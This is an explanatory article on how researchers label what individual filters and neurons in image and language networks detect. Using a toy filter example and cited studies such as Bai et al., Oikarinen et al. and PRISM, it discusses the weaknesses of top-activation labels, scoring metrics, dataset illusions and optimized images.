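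In a test on ResNet-50, paid raters gave the labels an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for the best earlier method. The raters saw only ten highly activating images per filter, so a label could score 5 without covering any weak activations. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring lower activations may give an incomplete picture of a filter, and say they know of no good solution.

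Bai and colleagues then used the labels to decide which filters a network needed. The network turned aerial photographs into lists of numbers, from which a separate classifier predicted the land cover. In one layer, half of the filters had labels unlike those of any other filter. Removing those filters lowered accuracy only from 71.6 to 71.5 per cent, while removing a random half lowered it to 69.0 per cent. The researchers took this as a sign that filters people can interpret matter more.

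But the classifier had been retrained after the filters were removed, so it could learn to rely on the ones that remained. With the original classifier, accuracy fell to 49.5 per cent, not much better than the 47.0 per cent for random removal, so the filters with unusual labels had been contributing a great deal.

Bai and colleagues also labelled filters in a network that sorts satellite photographs into ten kinds of land cover. About 30 per cent of the filters in its last group of layers had labels involving pink or purple. Removing these filters cut accuracy from 95.3 to 24.3 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the network relied on spurious links between colour and land cover. But they had labelled the filters using everyday photographs from ImageNet and Broden as well as satellite images. If the everyday photographs activated these filters most, the colours in the labels may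 have little to do with how the filters respond to satellite images. The network may depend on the filters' weaker responses to fields or forests, which the labels leave out.

### Scoring the label "A"

Suppose again that the toy filter's pattern A appears at 1 per cent of positions and pattern B at 20 per cent, always at full strength and never together. The label "A" fits every top image, but A causes only about 5 per cent of the firings.

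Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compare 18 ways of scoring a label. They define two of the simplest as follows:

recall = probability that the label applies, given that the filter fires

precision = probability that the filter fires, given that the label applies

Raters who check a label against top images are measuring recall, but they count only the strongest activations as firings. Correlation needs no such threshold, because it uses the size of every activation:

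r = average of (a − ā)(c − c̄) / (σₐ · σ꜀)

Here a is the activation and c is 1 where the label applies and 0 elsewhere. The bars mark averages, and each σ is a standard deviation.

To include a label that is too broad, let C be a third pattern that appears at another 29 per cent of positions and never fires the filter. If every activation above zero counts as a firing, the scores are:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
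|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| B | 95% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| A or B | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| A, B or C | 100% | 42% | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Recall is perfect for "A, B or C" because adding a pattern to a label can never lower recall. Precision is perfect for "A" because a label can leave out patterns without losing precision. IoU falls when a label includes a wrong pattern or leaves out a right one, and it scores "B" much higher than "A" because it counts a weak firing as much as a strong one. Correlation scores "A" higher than "B" because A's activations are five times as large.

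Correlation barely separates "A" from "A or B", though. Adding B to the label corrects the prediction that the filter doesn't respond to B, but a yes-or-no label then predicts as strong a response to B as to A. A weighted label such as "A + 0.2 × B", like Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, would have a correlation of 1.

The threshold matters just as much. If only activations above 2 counted as firings, the label "A" would have 100 per cent recall and precision, and an IoU of 1.

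Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, give a real example of a label with high precision. They labelled neurons in a layer near the end of a scene-recognition network. The same scores apply to these neurons, although they were not convolutional filters. To form each label, they compared images that activated the neuron above 80 per cent of its maximum with images that activated it below 20 per cent, leaving out those in between. They then searched the web for new images of the labelled object and confirmed the label if at least 80 per cent of them activated the neuron above the upper threshold.

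Neuron 43 was accepted as a detector of central reservations, the strips that divide a road. It fired strongly for 95.5 per cent of the images found with that search term, but also for 85.0 per cent of the images found with other terms. If central reservations made up 5 per cent of all the images, they would make up only about 6 per cent of the images for which the neuron fired strongly. Dalal and colleagues made the comparison with other images in a separate statistical test.

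### Which scores detect a bad label

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores by corrupting labels. In one test, they removed the label from a random half of the inputs it applied to. In the other, they added it to random inputs until it applied to twice as many. A useful score should fall in both tests, and they required it to do so for more than 90 per cent of neurons.

Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Adding labels never lowered recall, and removing labels lowered precision for only 46 per cent of neurons. On neurons whose function was already known, correlation also best distinguished correct labels from incorrect ones.

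Correlation failed when half of the inputs came from the strongest activations and half were random, which is a common way to save effort. The toy filter shows how this sampling can hide a weak response. A sample might contain 25 top images, all showing A, and 25 random images, of which five show B and the rest show neither pattern. The label "A" then has a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for "A or B". Over all positions the two labels had almost the same correlation, but this sample clearly favours the one that omits B.

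Even a score that passes both tests can miss a weak pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues' first test imitates labels that are too specific, which include those that name only one of a filter's patterns. But the test removes labels at random, from strong and weak activations alike. Suppose B appears at only 0.1 per cent of positions instead of 20 per cent. Over the full range, the label "A" has a correlation of 0.998 and "A or B" has one of 0.970, so adding a pattern that activates the filter lowers the score.

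### Labels that change with the dataset

The images that most activate a filter also depend on which images a researcher starts with. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues documented this problem in a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran sentences from four collections through BERT and read the ten from each collection that most activated a given neuron.

The sentences from a question-and-answer website that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each collection suggested a clear label for the neuron, but the labels had nothing in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across 25 neurons.

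"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" proposes three reasons why a neuron's top examples can suggest different concepts in different collections of sentences. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each collection. Sentences close together in that space tend to be about similar things, so the top ten share a theme even if the neuron does not encode it. People also sometimes see patterns that are not there. Two annotators both found a pattern in 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. They found patterns in 80 per cent of the sets selected by neurons and 82 per cent of those selected by random directions. A coherent set of top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron detects what they share.

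This result comes from one language model, and image models may behave differently, but the toy filter can produce a version of the same illusion. Its top images all show A in a dataset with plenty of A, and all show B in a dataset without A. Both labels describe real responses, but neither set of top images shows that the filter responds five times as strongly to A as to B.

A label can also be wrong within a single dataset. Olah and colleagues noticed that Network Dissection matched filter 3b:372 most closely to cats, although it appears to detect whiskers oriented to the left. Because cats and whiskers appear together, it is hard to tell from photographs of whole cats which label is right. If the filter responded weakly to other thin, parallel lines, this would look like a second function under the label "cat" but like a graded response under "whiskers".

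### Whether optimized images predict ordinary responses

Optimized images do not depend on a dataset in this way, but they have a related weakness. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether an optimized image activates a network the way ordinary photographs do. They used the final layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. If the optimized image for "cat" shows what normally excites the cat unit, it should activate many of the same filters in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

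Researchers compared each layer's activations for optimized images with its activations for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimized images scored close to 0, so photographs of cats were about as similar to the optimized image for "cat" as to photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

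Some difference is expected, because optimized images have unusual colours and textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for simple features, but argue that the similarity should appear by the middle layers, where filters respond to parts of objects. Their result gives reason to distrust optimized images of units deep in a network. It applies less to the curve detectors in mixed3b, which are much closer to the input and whose optimized images agreed with both photographs and drawings.

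Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. For neural networks in general, knowing which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, does not guarantee a correct prediction of whether any other input falls nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Another network can always have the same two extremes and behave differently in between. Predictions from an optimized image may still be right most of the time, because the proof only rules out a guarantee. They recommend using these images to explore what a unit might do, and other methods to confirm it.

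### When a short label is enough

Olah and colleagues compare an optimized image to a variable name in a computer program, which replaces an arbitrary number with something easier to remember. Someone studying hundreds of filters needs such names, and "curve detector" is more helpful than "3b:379" even if the filter sometimes responds to other things. Olah and colleagues never claimed that the image captures everything a filter does, and they also examined dataset examples and weights for the filters they studied closely.

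A label based on strong activations is also enough for tasks that use only strong activations. In the toy filter, a threshold of 2 separates A from everything else, however the filter responds to B below that threshold. Bai and colleagues similarly used real filters to detect classes that a network had never been trained to recognize. For each class, they found the filter whose label was closest to the class name and used its average activation as a detector. A randomly chosen image of the class activated the filter more than an image of something else about 70 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, which makes the detectors useful but far from reliable.

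The comparison with variable names fails when someone draws conclusions from the name alone. "This filter detects A" does not imply that the filter responds only when A is present, or that removing it would affect only the recognition of A.

### Giving a filter several labels

One remedy is to give a filter several labels. Bai and colleagues adapted Describe-and-Dissect to keep several of its five candidate labels, dropping any whose wording was too similar to a better one. One ResNet-50 filter received labels for polka dots, metal textures and black-and-white patterns. The labels could refer to separate patterns or to the same kind of surface, and comparing their wording cannot show which.

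*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method for language models that always gives a neuron five labels. It takes 1,000 passages from the top 1 per cent of the neuron's activations, sorts them by meaning into five groups with K-means, and has a language model label each group. If the five labels are similar, the neuron probably responds to one subject.

To score a label, PRISM generates new text about it and estimates how often that text activates the neuron more than ordinary text does. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels scored 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that gives one label. But the five labels averaged only 0.65, and picking the best of five raises the score by itself. With labels taken from other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The gain over those mismatched labels is therefore a better measure of what PRISM's labels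 add than the gain over the earlier method.

Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on generated examples favour labels that are too specific, so each of PRISM's five labels can score well even if together they omit a pattern.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) add a step that repeatedly revises each label by checking how well it predicts the neuron's activations. In three language models, they found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 patterns per neuron, depending on the model and layer. Revision raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. It did not change the number of patterns, which the method sets beforehand using text that strongly activates the neuron.

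### Finding a rare, weak pattern

Labelling more patterns only helps if the sample contains them. In the toy filter, A appears at 1 per cent of positions and B at 0.1 per cent, so PRISM's top 1 per cent would contain only A, and all five labels would describe versions of A. If A appeared at 0.2 per cent of positions, the 1,000 samples would include about 200 of A and 100 of B, and PRISM could find both. The same limit applies to NeuronScope and Describe-and-Dissect, which use smaller samples, although Describe-and-Dissect ranks images by average activation and might include one that B covers almost completely.

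Sampling from evenly spaced activation bands, as Cammarata and colleagues did for 3b:379 and Gorton did for learned features, does not depend on A being rare. But faint examples of A can still outnumber B within its own band. If B accounts for 5 per cent of the activations there, the chances of seeing it are:

| Images from the band | At least one image of B | At least three images of B |
|---|---|---|
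| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 88% |

Suppose a filter responds most strongly to feature A and more weakly to feature B, so that a band of weaker responses contains both images of B and faint examples of A. A single image of B would probably look like noise, and a researcher may need to see 100 images from the band to notice a pattern. A single label for the whole band, as in clustered explanations, would still describe the faint examples of A. Sorting each band's images into groups, as PRISM does for the top 1 per cent of responses, could separate B from A.

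Another approach deliberately uses the effect that misled researchers in BERT. Removing every image that contains A leaves B at the top of the ranking, however weak or rare B is. This works well if people can recognize A reliably. For 3b:379, researchers would have to find photographs without even a faint curve, which Cammarata found hard to judge.
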